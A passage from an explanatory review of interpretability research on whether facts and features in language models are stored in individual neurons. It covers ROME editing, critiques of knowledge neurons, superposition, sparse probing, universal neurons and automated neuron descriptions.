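new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C records how the layer's activations vary together in Wikipedia text, and the formula uses it to limit the damage to other memories. Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives exactly v\*.

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and a single output number, with W = (0.5, 0.2), k\* = (1, 2) and C the identity matrix, so that C has no effect. The output for this key is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. To raise it to 1.9, ROME adds 0.2 to the first weight and 0.4 to the second, and the output becomes 0.7 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.9. The output for another subject, with the key (2, −1), is 0.8 both before and after the edit. The more active neuron received the larger change, but both weights changed. In a real layer ROME changes the output weights of nearly all the neurons, so even a perfect edit wouldn't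 show that a few neurons hold the fact.

Meng and colleagues compared ROME with other methods on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements they had compiled for this purpose. The table gives results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL. The first two columns show the percentage of cases in which the model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The last column shows how often, in percent, the old answer still has the higher probability for similar subjects that share it, such as other Seattle landmarks.

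| Method | New answer preferred, edited prompt | New answer preferred, paraphrases | Old answer preferred, similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

The knowledge-neuron edit gained only 6.5 points on the edited prompt. Fine-tuning inserted the new fact but also applied it to similar subjects, which ROME mostly avoided. For example, after ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he worked with "a fellow physician", and it placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as it had before the edit.

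Meng and colleagues also tried the edit at other tokens and layers. It worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, where causal tracing had shown the largest average effects. They took this agreement as confirmation that those layers store the facts.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

An agreement between two averages may not hold for individual facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, therefore compared tracing and editing one fact at a time. They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters and 28 layers, could complete correctly. For each fact they measured the tracing effect at a layer, restoring five neighbouring layers at once, and then edited that layer with ROME. They scored the edit by how much of the possible gain in the new answer's probability it achieved:

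rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

If tracing shows where a fact is stored, and a fact is easiest to overwrite where it is stored, edits should work better at layers with large tracing effects. In GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual target, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

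The second figure partly reflects how well ROME works. Its average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the high scores are also a problem for the storage claim, because tracing placed many facts outside the layers that ROME usually edits. Hase and colleagues found the same lack of a relationship when they scored paraphrases and similar subjects, tested GPT-2 XL, used another dataset, or located facts by zeroing hidden states instead of restoring them.

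They thought inserting a false answer might be the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing, so they tried four others. The table uses their example prompt, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

| Editing problem | Goal of the edit |
|---|---|
| Error injection (the usual problem) | Make the model answer "Sweden" |
| Tracing reversal | Make it give the answer it gave when noise hid the subject |
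| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Make it answer "Spain" even with noise on the subject |

Hase et al. (2023) tested five kinds of edit with ROME, with a related method that spreads the change over several layers (MEMIT), and with fine-tuning of one layer or five. Once the edited layer was known, adding the tracing effect explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variance in edit success. The relationship was clearest for fact forcing, which has little practical use but most resembles the tracing procedure. Tracing was almost no help for erasure, even though knowing a fact's location would seem most useful there.

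Hase and colleagues suggest that a fact could be stored in many layers but happens to be stored in only some of them. An edit to another layer can then override what those layers contribute, because each layer adds its output to the same hidden state. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle layer could hold any fact. On either account, a successful edit to a layer is poor evidence that the fact was originally stored there. Hase and colleagues tested layers rather than neurons, but the same problem applies to Dai and colleagues' edits.

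Other researchers reply that location affects how durable an edit is. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, distinguished the components that look up a fact about a subject from those that turn it into an answer. When they trained only the lookup components, the edits held up better when the question format changed, and the model was harder to retrain to give the original answer. This doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, who used a different method of localisation and did not test attempts to recover the old fact. An edit near the output may change the answer but leave the stored fact available through another route. However, the lookup components are again whole layers, so the result supports localisation only at that scale.

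### Neurons for "this" and "these"

Dai and colleagues assumed that their method found neurons for facts. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same method and thresholds to grammar. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". BERT had to fill in the determiner, the word before the noun. Niu and colleagues took 283 combinations of determiner and noun, placed each in 1,000 sentences, and looked for neurons with high attribution scores across them.

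Niu and colleagues found the same neuron in BERT's upper layers for every combination with "these" or "those", and another for most combinations with "this" or "that". Neither neuron appeared in the results for the opposite grammatical number. When they set the plural neuron to zero, other plural words such as "several" and "both" also became less likely, and most singular words became more likely. The neuron therefore affected more than the four words used to find it.

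Besides one neuron for singular and one for plural, the method found a third, which appeared for about 90% of the combinations with "this" and "that" but also for 3% of those with "these". Niu and colleagues left it out because zeroing it did not have a clean effect on grammatical number. The results depend on which word is missing. When BERT had to supply the noun instead of the determiner, they listed more than 20 neurons each for singular and plural.

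Zeroing the number neurons shifted BERT's probabilities but rarely changed which determiner it ranked higher. The share of sentences in which it gave the right determiner the higher probability fell from 100% to 94.8%, and by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points in three similar tests. Like the LSTM in Lakretz and colleagues' experiments, BERT must have other ways to represent grammatical number, at least when the noun is close by.

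Editing facts through knowledge neurons has also been unreliable in larger models. Niu and colleagues cite success rates for two models and two datasets from *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which measured the percentage of such edits that produced the intended answer.

| Model | zsRE | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| T5-XL | 22.51 | 47.86 |
| GPT-J | 11.34 | 1.66 |

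Success rates vary too widely to give a general figure for the method. Changing the neurons that attribution selects almost never works on CounterFact in GPT-J. This is the more serious result for the theory, because ROME changes the model's answers in almost every case with the same model and dataset.

### Reversed and synonymous wording

ROME passes the usual tests of paraphrase, so Niu and colleagues tested it in harder ways. They edited GPT-2 XL to give Rome instead of Ottawa as the capital of Canada. The model then completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". They also edited the model to recommend seeing a lawyer instead of a dentist about a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist when the prompt said "tooth pain". On larger sets of examples, ROME changed the answer to the edited prompt in at least 96% of cases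 in GPT-2 XL and in all cases in LLaMA-2 7B, but did much worse on reversals and synonyms.

These failures are unsurprising because ROME stores the new answer under the activations for one subject, such as "toothache". Any wording that produces sufficiently different activations will not retrieve it. Meng and colleagues had already noted that their edits work in only one direction, and that changing both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and its reverse takes two edits.

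Reversal is also a harder test than it seems. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, Niu and colleagues expected the model to complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". It answered "Italy", which is still true unless the edit also removes Italy's capital. The synonym test is fairer, since somebody who believed that lawyers treat toothaches would say the same of tooth pain. Another good test is whether the model updates facts that follow from the edit. If an edit changes somebody's university from Dublin to Harvard, the model should also change the city where that person studied. Yao and colleagues found that editing methods passed such tests about half the time, compared with about 90% for simple rephrasing.

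Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. Part of their evidence is that zeroing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely. The word usually goes with plural nouns, but it isn't grammatically plural, since English allows "scattered rioting". They infer that the neuron tracks how often words occur together. This is plausible, but "scattered" also implies several things or places, so a neuron that responded to the idea of plurality could have the same effect.

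The failure on synonyms is better support for their conclusion, because it shows that the edit changed a link between particular wordings. But this is evidence about what ROME wrote into the model, and the original fact may have had many more connections. Finding neurons for grammar shows that the attribution method picks out neurons that influence a chosen word, whatever the reason for that word, so the method cannot by itself identify stores of factual knowledge. It does not show that no neurons serve facts. Whether associations between words count as "knowledge" is partly a matter of definition, but if they don't extend to synonyms or consequences, an engineer cannot correct a fact by changing one of them.

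### Different neurons for the same fact

If a few neurons hold a fact, they should appear however a question about it is worded. Dai and colleagues kept only the neurons that most phrasings had in common, which hides how much the phrasings disagreed. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, measured the disagreement directly. They found the neurons for each phrasing separately and calculated a consistency score:

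consistency = neurons selected for more than one phrasing / neurons selected for any phrasing

Suppose three phrasings give the sets {a, b, c}, {b, c, d} and {e}. Two of the five neurons, b and c, appear in more than one set, so the score is 2/5 = 0.4. Requiring a neuron to appear in all three sets would give 0.

Chen and colleagues scored 27,610 facts from ParaRel, the dataset Dai and colleagues used, and classed a fact as inconsistent if it scored below 0.1. They repeated the search with three attribution methods. The table shows the share of facts that all three classed as inconsistent, and the average score of the remaining facts under Dai and colleagues' method.

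| Model | Inconsistent by all three methods | Average score of consistent facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42% | 0.21 |
| LLaMA2-7b | 55% | 0.21 |
| LLaMA3-8b | 77% | 0.16 |

Even the facts classed as consistent had low scores. In LLaMA3-8b, about five in six of the neurons selected for such a fact appeared for only one phrasing. The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three are versions of integrated gradients and could share the same errors.

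They also erased neurons by setting their weights to zero. An erasure succeeds if the model then answers questions about the fact wrongly but answers other questions as before. The table shows the results for LLaMA3-8b. The last column concerns perplexity on ordinary text.

| Facts | Neurons erased | Wrong on the same phrasing | Wrong on other phrasings | Unrelated answers kept | Rise in perplexity |
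|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Those for one phrasing | 28% | 30% | 83% | 4% |
| Consistent | Those for any phrasing | 30% | 35% | 80% | 18% |
| Inconsistent | Those for one phrasing | 34% | 4% | 90% | 5% |
| Inconsistent | Those for any phrasing | 36% | 40% | 50% | 105% |

For inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons for one phrasing hardly affected answers to the other phrasings. Erasing the neurons for all phrasings did, but it also doubled the model's perplexity and changed half of the unrelated answers. Chen and colleagues did not report erasing the same number of random neurons, so some of this damage may be due just to the number of neurons erased. In every row, the model still answered the same phrasing correctly about two-thirds of the time or more, so even the neurons selected for one question were rarely essential to answering it.

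### Could noise explain the disagreement?

Attribution scores contain errors, and a neuron just above the cut-off for one phrasing may fall just below it for another. The consistency score is very sensitive to this because neurons that appear only once accumulate in the denominator. Suppose a fact has nine phrasings, and each selects the same four neurons plus n others that appear nowhere else. The score is

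4 / (4 + 9n)

With n = 4, half of the neurons in every set are perfectly stable, but the score is only 4/40 = 0.1. With n = 5, the score falls to 0.08 and the fact counts as inconsistent. Dai and colleagues' filter would keep exactly the four stable neurons in both cases. A low score therefore doesn't show that a fact has no stable neurons.

Chen and colleagues did not measure how much the sets of neurons change when the question stays essentially the same, such as when an irrelevant sentence is added before it. Without that baseline, it is unclear how much of the disagreement between phrasings comes from the attribution method. The sharp increase from GPT-2 to LLaMA3-8b could also arise because the method works less well in larger models, rather than because those models store facts differently.

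The erasure results make noise a less convincing explanation of the whole pattern. If each set contained four neurons that every phrasing needed, erasing one set should have damaged the answers to all the phrasings. Instead, the model answered wrongly in 34% of cases for the phrasing used to find the erased set, and in only 4% for the others. The selected neurons therefore influence the answer, but mostly for the phrasing used to find them.

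Another result from Chen and colleagues suggests that some neurons do serve several phrasings of these facts. They ranked neurons by a score that rewards a high average attribution across phrasings and penalises variation between them:

score = 0.7 × average − 0.3 × standard deviation

Erasing the top neurons in this ranking made LLaMA3-8b give wrong answers to other phrasings of inconsistent facts in 30% of cases, up from 4%, while perplexity rose by only 9%. The ranking resembles Dai and colleagues' original filter, and its results restore much of what the first comparison seemed to rule out. The evidence counts against a fixed, complete set of neurons for each fact, but it is compatible with some neurons contributing to a fact across many wordings.

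### Attention and knowledge circuits

Chen and colleagues propose "query localisation" instead, in which the neurons involved depend on the question and attention helps to select them. To test this, they lowered or raised the attention scores at positions that received especially high attention. Lowering the scores reduced both the activations of the question's knowledge neurons and the probability of the right answer. The activations of random neurons and of the knowledge neurons for other phrasings changed much less.

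Feed-forward neurons can respond only to what reaches their token position, so attention must influence them to some extent. In the experiment, it had the strongest influence on the neurons selected for the question, but those neurons were also chosen for being influential and may be more sensitive to any disruption. Comparing the effect with that of equally large changes to other attention scores would help to separate these explanations.

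*Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the recall of a fact to a circuit, a set of connected attention heads and feed-forward layers. One part might identify the subject, another might add its properties to the hidden state, and an attention head might carry the relevant property to the end of the prompt. This would explain why zeroing a few neurons seldom removes a fact, and why changing a later component can alter the answer without affecting the components that look it up. A circuit localises a fact much less narrowly than a few neurons would, because its components can span most of the network's depth and may also serve many other facts.

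### Spare neurons and other languages

A fact can also survive ablation because several neurons carry it. Members of Chen and colleagues' group call these degenerate knowledge neurons, borrowing a term from biology for different parts that can do the same job. Redundancy is compatible with localisation if the copies together form a small set. But it makes private information harder to remove, because one missed copy may be enough to bring it back.

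Asking a question in different languages is a stricter test than paraphrasing it, since the versions may share no words. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2024), from the same group, reports neurons that the attribution method selects for the same fact in more than one language. Chen and colleagues note that other studies have found neurons specific to a single language. A neuron that contributes to "Dublin" in both English and Chinese is less likely to depend on the wording of the question. But it could still contribute to answers about capitals in general, as some of Dai and colleagues' neurons probably did, so finding it in two languages does not show that it stores one particular fact.

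### Commonsense knowledge

In *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023), Gupta, Mondal and colleagues used GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL to classify short statements about everyday events as plausible or implausible, then tried to correct the errors. Standard MEMIT, which edits at the subject of a statement, did poorly. Results improved when they also considered edits at the verb and the object and chose the layers separately for each. The improved method beat fine-tuning by about 11 points on F1, a score that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

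They concluded that commonsense judgements depend on weights that can be located and edited. But they had to consider verbs and objects, which suggests that these judgements draw on information at more positions than a fact about the Space Needle does. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs*, examined longer answers in ordinary sentences and found the relevant knowledge spread across both feed-forward and attention layers. The length of these answers could explain some of the spread, since each word depends on different information. Neither study identifies a few neurons for a piece of common sense, and given Hase and colleagues' results, successful edits should not be treated as proof of where such knowledge is stored.

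### The same neurons for Paris and Jupiter

*Darkness Visible* (2026) retested the attribution method and found a different problem. It applied the method to one layer of 3,072 neurons, using 20 prompts with answers as different as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au", the symbol for gold. Eight neurons each ranked among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts. If the method found neurons that store particular facts, the top 20 should have differed more from prompt to prompt. On average, 7.3 of the top 20 belonged to a group of 27 neurons that the study had already identified as directing the flow of information, compared with about 0.18 expected by chance.

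Three of the eight neurons, numbers 1611, 2044 and 2910 in layer 11, match neurons on Niu and colleagues' list for GPT-2 by layer and number. That list concerns the choice of masculine words such as "himself", not capitals or planets. The overlap is far too large to be a coincidence if both lists refer to the same network, and it fits the idea that the method often picks neurons with a broad influence on the output.

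In *Darkness Visible*, zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average, the opposite of what Dai and colleagues found. According to the paper, these neurons push the model towards common function words, so removing them lets the factual answer through. It concludes that the neurons route information and that facts arrive through attention. The evidence that facts arrive through attention is thin, since disabling attention heads lowered the answer's probability by only 1.4 points.

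The retest covers only a few prompts and one layer. Dai and colleagues' full procedure should also filter out many such neurons, since the sets it found for facts with different relations hardly overlapped. But the result is a clear reason for caution about studies that pick the neurons with the highest attribution scores on a single prompt and call them a store of knowledge.

### One neuron for Barack Obama

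The most favourable recent evidence for single neurons concerns the subjects of facts. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for "entity cells", neurons that respond consistently to one person, place or thing whatever the text asks about it. They used 200 well-known entities and prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". At the last token of the name, they expressed each neuron's activation as z, the number of standard deviations from its average on general prompts, and ranked the neurons by

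stability = (average z)² / standard deviation of z

A neuron with an average z of 6 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 18. One with an average of 10 but a standard deviation of 20 scores only 5, because its response varies too much with the rest of the prompt.

In Qwen2.5-7B, a 28-layer model from 2024, the top neuron was in the first six layers for 99% of the entities. For Barack Obama it was neuron 10941 in layer 2. Yona and colleagues multiplied this neuron's activation by −3, which reversed and tripled its contribution. By their measure, the model's recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its recall of facts about Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 entities, the top neuron passed automated checks for a similarly specific effect. However, reversing an activation is more drastic than setting it to zero, so the test does not show that the model fails when the neuron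 is only set to zero.

Yona and colleagues also tested whether activating an entity's neuron could replace its name in a question. They replaced the name with "X", gave that position the average hidden vector for all entities, and then activated the neuron for the missing entity. On 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the name, one of its five most likely next tokens began a correct answer in 63.3% of cases, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron or none. This is strong evidence that one neuron can point the model to an entity, but the 63.3% is somewhat inflated because they tried nine activation strengths for each entity, up to 200 times the neuron's normal difference from average, and reported the best result.

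The neurons were also robust to changes of wording. The top-ranked neuron for "Barack Obama" stayed the same for most misspellings of the name, and the one for "Paris" stayed the same in several languages. In the full list, however, Madrid shares a neuron with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy shares one with Helen of Troy. The method measures activations at the end of the name, so some of these neurons may respond to the final word rather than the entity.

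An entity neuron is also different from a knowledge neuron. Suppressing it affects many facts about Obama at once, which suggests that it helps the model identify the subject before later layers retrieve the facts. Yona and colleagues likewise describe these neurons as access points to distributed circuits. Six other models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, also had candidate neurons in their early layers, but changing them had much less consistent effects outside the Qwen family. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B had nearly the same neurons as the original.

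## Whether the single neuron is the right unit, 2022 onwards

Even some of the entity neurons in Qwen2.5-7B served two names, such as Troy and Helen of Troy. Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains this by superposition, in which features outnumber neurons and have overlapping directions (patterns of activation across several neurons). If this explanation is right, some neurons are bound to be polysemantic, and researchers who look for one neuron per concept, fact or skill may be looking for the wrong unit.

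### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent three features that are equally important and equally rare. According to Elhage and colleagues, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

A feature that is present adds its vector to the layer's two activations, and the next layer reads a feature by multiplying the activations by the same vector. When only feature 1 is present, the activations are (1, 0) and the readings are

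feature 1: 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

feature 2: 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5

feature 3: 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × (−0.87) = −0.5

The two readings of −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees, are interference from feature 1. A ReLU after the reading sets both to zero, leaving the correct answer (1, 0, 0). If features 1 and 2 are both present, each lowers the other's reading from 1 to 0.5. If all three are present, their vectors cancel, and the activations are the same as when no feature is present.

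Superposition therefore works well only if features rarely occur together. The table compares the triangle with a layer that gives one neuron each to two of the features and always predicts the average value of the third. In this comparison, features are independent and either absent or present at strength 1. The error is the expected sum of squared errors over the three features.

| Inputs containing a given feature | Inputs with one feature, out of those with any | Error, triangle | Error, one neuron each for two features |
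|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 0.00015 | 0.0099 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.017 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 43% | 0.56 | 0.25 |

The triangle's error is about 65 times smaller than the error from ignoring one feature if each feature is present in 1% of inputs, but larger if each is present in half of them.

The cost is that neither neuron stands for a single feature. Neuron 1 goes up for feature 1 and down for the other two, while neuron 2 goes up for feature 2 and down for feature 3. Turning the triangle doesn't help, because a neuron ignores a feature only if the feature's direction is at right angles to the neuron's axis, and at most one of the three can be. Ablation gives a confusing picture too:

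| Feature present | Its reading, both neurons intact | Neuron 1 at zero | Neuron 2 at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

A researcher who tested only feature 1 would conclude that neuron 1 stores it. Setting neuron 2 to zero makes features 2 and 3 produce identical activations, so the next layer receives the same input for both.

### What small networks learn

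Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. They trained tiny networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. With five features of varying importance and two dimensions, a network whose features were always present gave one dimension each to the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Networks without the final ReLU never developed superposition, because they could not filter out interference between features.

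Features that never occurred together tended to share a dimension, pointing in opposite directions, while features that occurred together tended to get separate dimensions. If real networks behave the same way, a polysemantic neuron will often respond to features from different kinds of text, and a researcher who tests it on one kind may find only one of those features.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling (2025)* found that more frequent features tend to be better represented in toy networks with 1,000 features. It also found that weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, changes the degree of superposition. Other training settings, dropout and batch normalisation, changed the number of concept units in image classifiers.

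Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far these results carry over to real networks. They also describe an opposing pressure that encourages features to line up with neurons, because the function f acts on each FFN neuron separately. The rotation test had already shown such alignment in AlexNet. Researchers have to measure how the two pressures balance.

### Probes limited to k neurons

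Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, measured how many neurons a probe needs to detect a feature in seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained probes that could use at most k neurons of a layer and lowered k from 256 to 1. The probes had to detect more than 100 features, including the language of a text, parts of speech and people's occupations. For small k they used an algorithm that provably finds the best set of neurons from a shortlist, so a poor result would not be due to a poor ranking of the shortlisted neurons.

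Single neurons, mostly in the middle layers, were good at detecting features that describe a whole passage. One neuron was active for French text, and another for the word "return" only in code written in Go. Gurnee and colleagues also set such neurons to zero. In the smallest model, this raised the prediction loss on French text by 8% and barely affected other text. In the largest model, zeroing one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. The effect was 40 times smaller in a model with about 43 times as many neurons (524,000 rather than 12,000). A neuron in a large model can therefore identify French accurately but have little effect on the model's predictions.

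Even these neurons don't match their labels perfectly. The French neuron also activated on French names in other languages, and many code neurons didn't activate on code comments. Another neuron seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, with an F1 score above 0.95, but less than half of its activations over a larger text were on titles. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare among the probe's negative examples to lower the score.

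The results were different for compound words such as "social security", which the model reads as two tokens and has to recognise as having a new meaning together. For each of 21 such phrases, the probes found many early-layer neurons that were active for the phrase and not for phrases containing only one of its words. But when Gurnee and colleagues ran the models on hundreds of millions of tokens, the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. For one of them, 16 of the 20 strongest activations in an even larger sample of text were on German words beginning with "Schönhe".

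The sum of three of these neurons' activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other phrase observed. Each neuron has other triggers, but the three do not share them, so only "social security" makes the sum high. Superposition suits this task because only one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so the features never occur together, and the triangle makes no errors when that is true.

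However, a probe may need several neurons even without superposition. A model might recognise athletes with separate neurons for football players, baseball players and so on, each with a clear meaning. It might also represent "living female soccer player" by combining three neurons for "living", "female" and "soccer player". Counting neurons cannot distinguish either case from superposition. Checking which neurons are active together can identify the first case but not the second.

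Larger models represented features with fewer neurons on average, but not consistently. Parts of speech and compound words needed about as many neurons at every size. Some facts about people were represented well by a single neuron only in larger models. In other cases a larger model could split a feature, for example by using separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting instead of one for capital letters. Results from BERT-base or GPT-2 therefore don't show whether larger models use more or fewer neurons per feature.

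### Neurons that recur across training runs

If a neuron has a clear role because the task calls for it, a model trained from different starting weights should have a similar one. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in this respect. They recorded every neuron on 100 million tokens and searched each of the other four models for the neuron whose activations correlated best with it. As a baseline they used random mixtures of the neurons in a layer:

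excess correlation = average of (best match with a neuron − best match with a mixture)

A neuron with an average best match of 0.75 and a baseline of 0.2 scores 0.55, the difference between the two. The researchers called neurons scoring above 0.5 universal, a cut-off they acknowledge is arbitrary. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium passed, about 1.3%, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 Small.

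Many of the universal neurons had an obvious role. One was active almost only when the previous token contained a comma, and another in medical texts. Others had a consistent effect on the output. One made numbers between 1700 and 2050 less likely, and some made the next-token probabilities more or less concentrated without favouring a particular word. Another group could effectively switch off an attention head by making it attend to the first token.

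Gurnee and colleagues expected universal neurons to respond to a single feature, and the activations fit this. The neurons were inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, whereas the inputs to other neurons followed roughly a bell curve. But a neuron that responds to several rare features could show the same pattern. The universal neurons also typically had large weights and strongly negative constant terms, a combination that the 2023 probing study had treated as a sign of superposition in early layers. Nor does finding the same neuron in several models show that it responds to only one feature. In the toy networks, which features shared a dimension depended on how often they occurred together, so five models trained on the same text could group the same unrelated features.

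Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five copies of GPT-2 Small through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% after 100,000 steps to 5.7% after 300,000, and over 80% of those found at one stage were still universal at the next. Lowering the cut-off for universality from 0.5 to 0.4 roughly doubled the final share, to 11.3%.

Zeroing the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, especially in the first layer. Nandan and colleagues also report that zeroing "all" non-universal neurons changed little. If they did zero all of them, GPT-2 hardly needs 94% of its feed-forward neurons, which is very hard to believe. They describe these neurons as a control in their methods, so they may have zeroed a smaller sample. The result is good evidence that universal neurons matter, but it isn't good evidence that the other neurons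 are unimportant.

At least 94% of the neurons in these models had no close counterpart in another copy. A knowledge neuron's index in BERT-base may therefore be specific to one training run, even if every copy stores the same fact. Matching neurons one by one cannot show whether another copy represents the fact with a different combination of neurons.

### Descriptions written by language models

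People can examine a few hundred neurons by hand, but not hundreds of thousands. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a description of every neuron in GPT-2 from texts that activated it. A language model, given the description and the text but not the real activations, then predicted how active the neuron would be on each token. They scored the description by how closely these predictions matched the real activations.

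Huang and colleagues (2023) then tested whether the descriptions were right about when a neuron is active and what it does. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little causal effect on the model's use of the concept described. A description can score well by predicting most tokens roughly right, but the claim that a neuron detects a concept is wrong whenever the neuron misses the concept or responds to something else.

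A single description cannot fit a polysemantic neuron. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o list everything that seemed to activate a neuron and split the list into single conditions. A clustering algorithm grouped similar conditions, and GPT-4o then revised each group's description up to five times, using feedback from a similar prediction score. They studied the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B.

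| Model | Meanings per neuron, average by layer | Score before revision | Score after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.33 to 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.2 to 2.5 | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0.46 to 0.49 | 0.56 to 0.59 |

The scores are correlations between predicted and actual activations. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in activation that the predictions can account for, which here is about 15% to 44%. The improvement from revision may be somewhat inflated, because Liu and colleagues chose the best of up to 40 candidates using the same kind of score that they reported. They did not intervene on the neurons, so Huang and colleagues' objection about causal effects still applies.

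The number of meanings per neuron is also uncertain. One Llama neuron received six descriptions, including one for the "#" that begins a comment in Python and one for the first character of a comment on a new line. These two could easily be one meaning. But the descriptions start from texts that activate the neuron strongly, so they may miss meanings that activate it weakly. Frequently active neurons may also be unusually polysemantic, whereas the universal neurons in GPT-2 were rarely active.

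### Ranking neurons without describing them

Finding the neurons that matter for a task doesn't require a description of each one. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, score neurons by how consistently they contribute to a layer's output. On a given token, a neuron with activation a and output vector v scores

a × (v · d)

where d is a vector of length 1 in the direction of the whole layer's output. A neuron that pushes the same way as the rest of the layer gets a positive score, and one that pushes the opposite way gets a negative score. The method averages the scores over many tokens, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, and ranks the neurons within each layer. It can also skip neurons that rank highly on ordinary Wikipedia text. Because it needs no gradients, it takes less than a hundredth of the extra computation of the gradient-based methods in the comparison.

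The researchers ranked neurons in Qwen3-4B on programming problems from the MBPP+ test and set the top ones to zero. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Feed-forward neurons set to zero | MBPP+ (programming) | HumanEval+ (programming) | MATH-500 (mathematics) | MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 83.5 | 94.4 | 81.4 |
| Top 5 per layer | 74.3 | 0.0 | 92.8 | 81.8 |
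| Top 5 per layer by average activation | 81.8 | 3.7 | 93.4 | 81.2 |
| Top 1% per layer, skipping general neurons | 3.2 | 1.2 | 85.4 | 82.4 |

The second row casts some doubt on the last row's apparently strong evidence that a small share of neurons supports programming. Both programming tests ask for short Python programs, but zeroing five neurons per layer reduced the HumanEval+ score to zero and lowered the MBPP+ score by only 8 points. A model that still solves most MBPP+ problems can program, so it may have failed HumanEval+ for another reason, such as giving answers in the wrong form. Zeroing neurons chosen only for high average activation had nearly the same effect.

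The model's perplexity, which doesn't depend on the form of the answer, gives better support. Zeroing the top 1% raised it by 77% on the programming problems, 24% on the mathematics problems and 3% on Wikipedia text. The filter partly explains the small effect on Wikipedia, but not the difference between programming and mathematics.

Wang and colleagues also looked for neurons responsible for the use of comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python. Zeroing ten of these neurons per layer reduced the number of MBPP+ solutions with a comprehension from 55 to 16, while zeroing neurons chosen for programming in general reduced it only to 44. Of the 16 solutions that still used a comprehension, 87.5% were correct, compared with 92.7% of the original 55. These figures leave out the solutions that had stopped using comprehensions.

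These experiments locate sets of neurons by intervention and don't depend on each neuron having one meaning. The researchers acknowledge that their score may miss features that exist only in combinations of neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions that overlap, one response is to look for the directions themselves. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a long list:

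x ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

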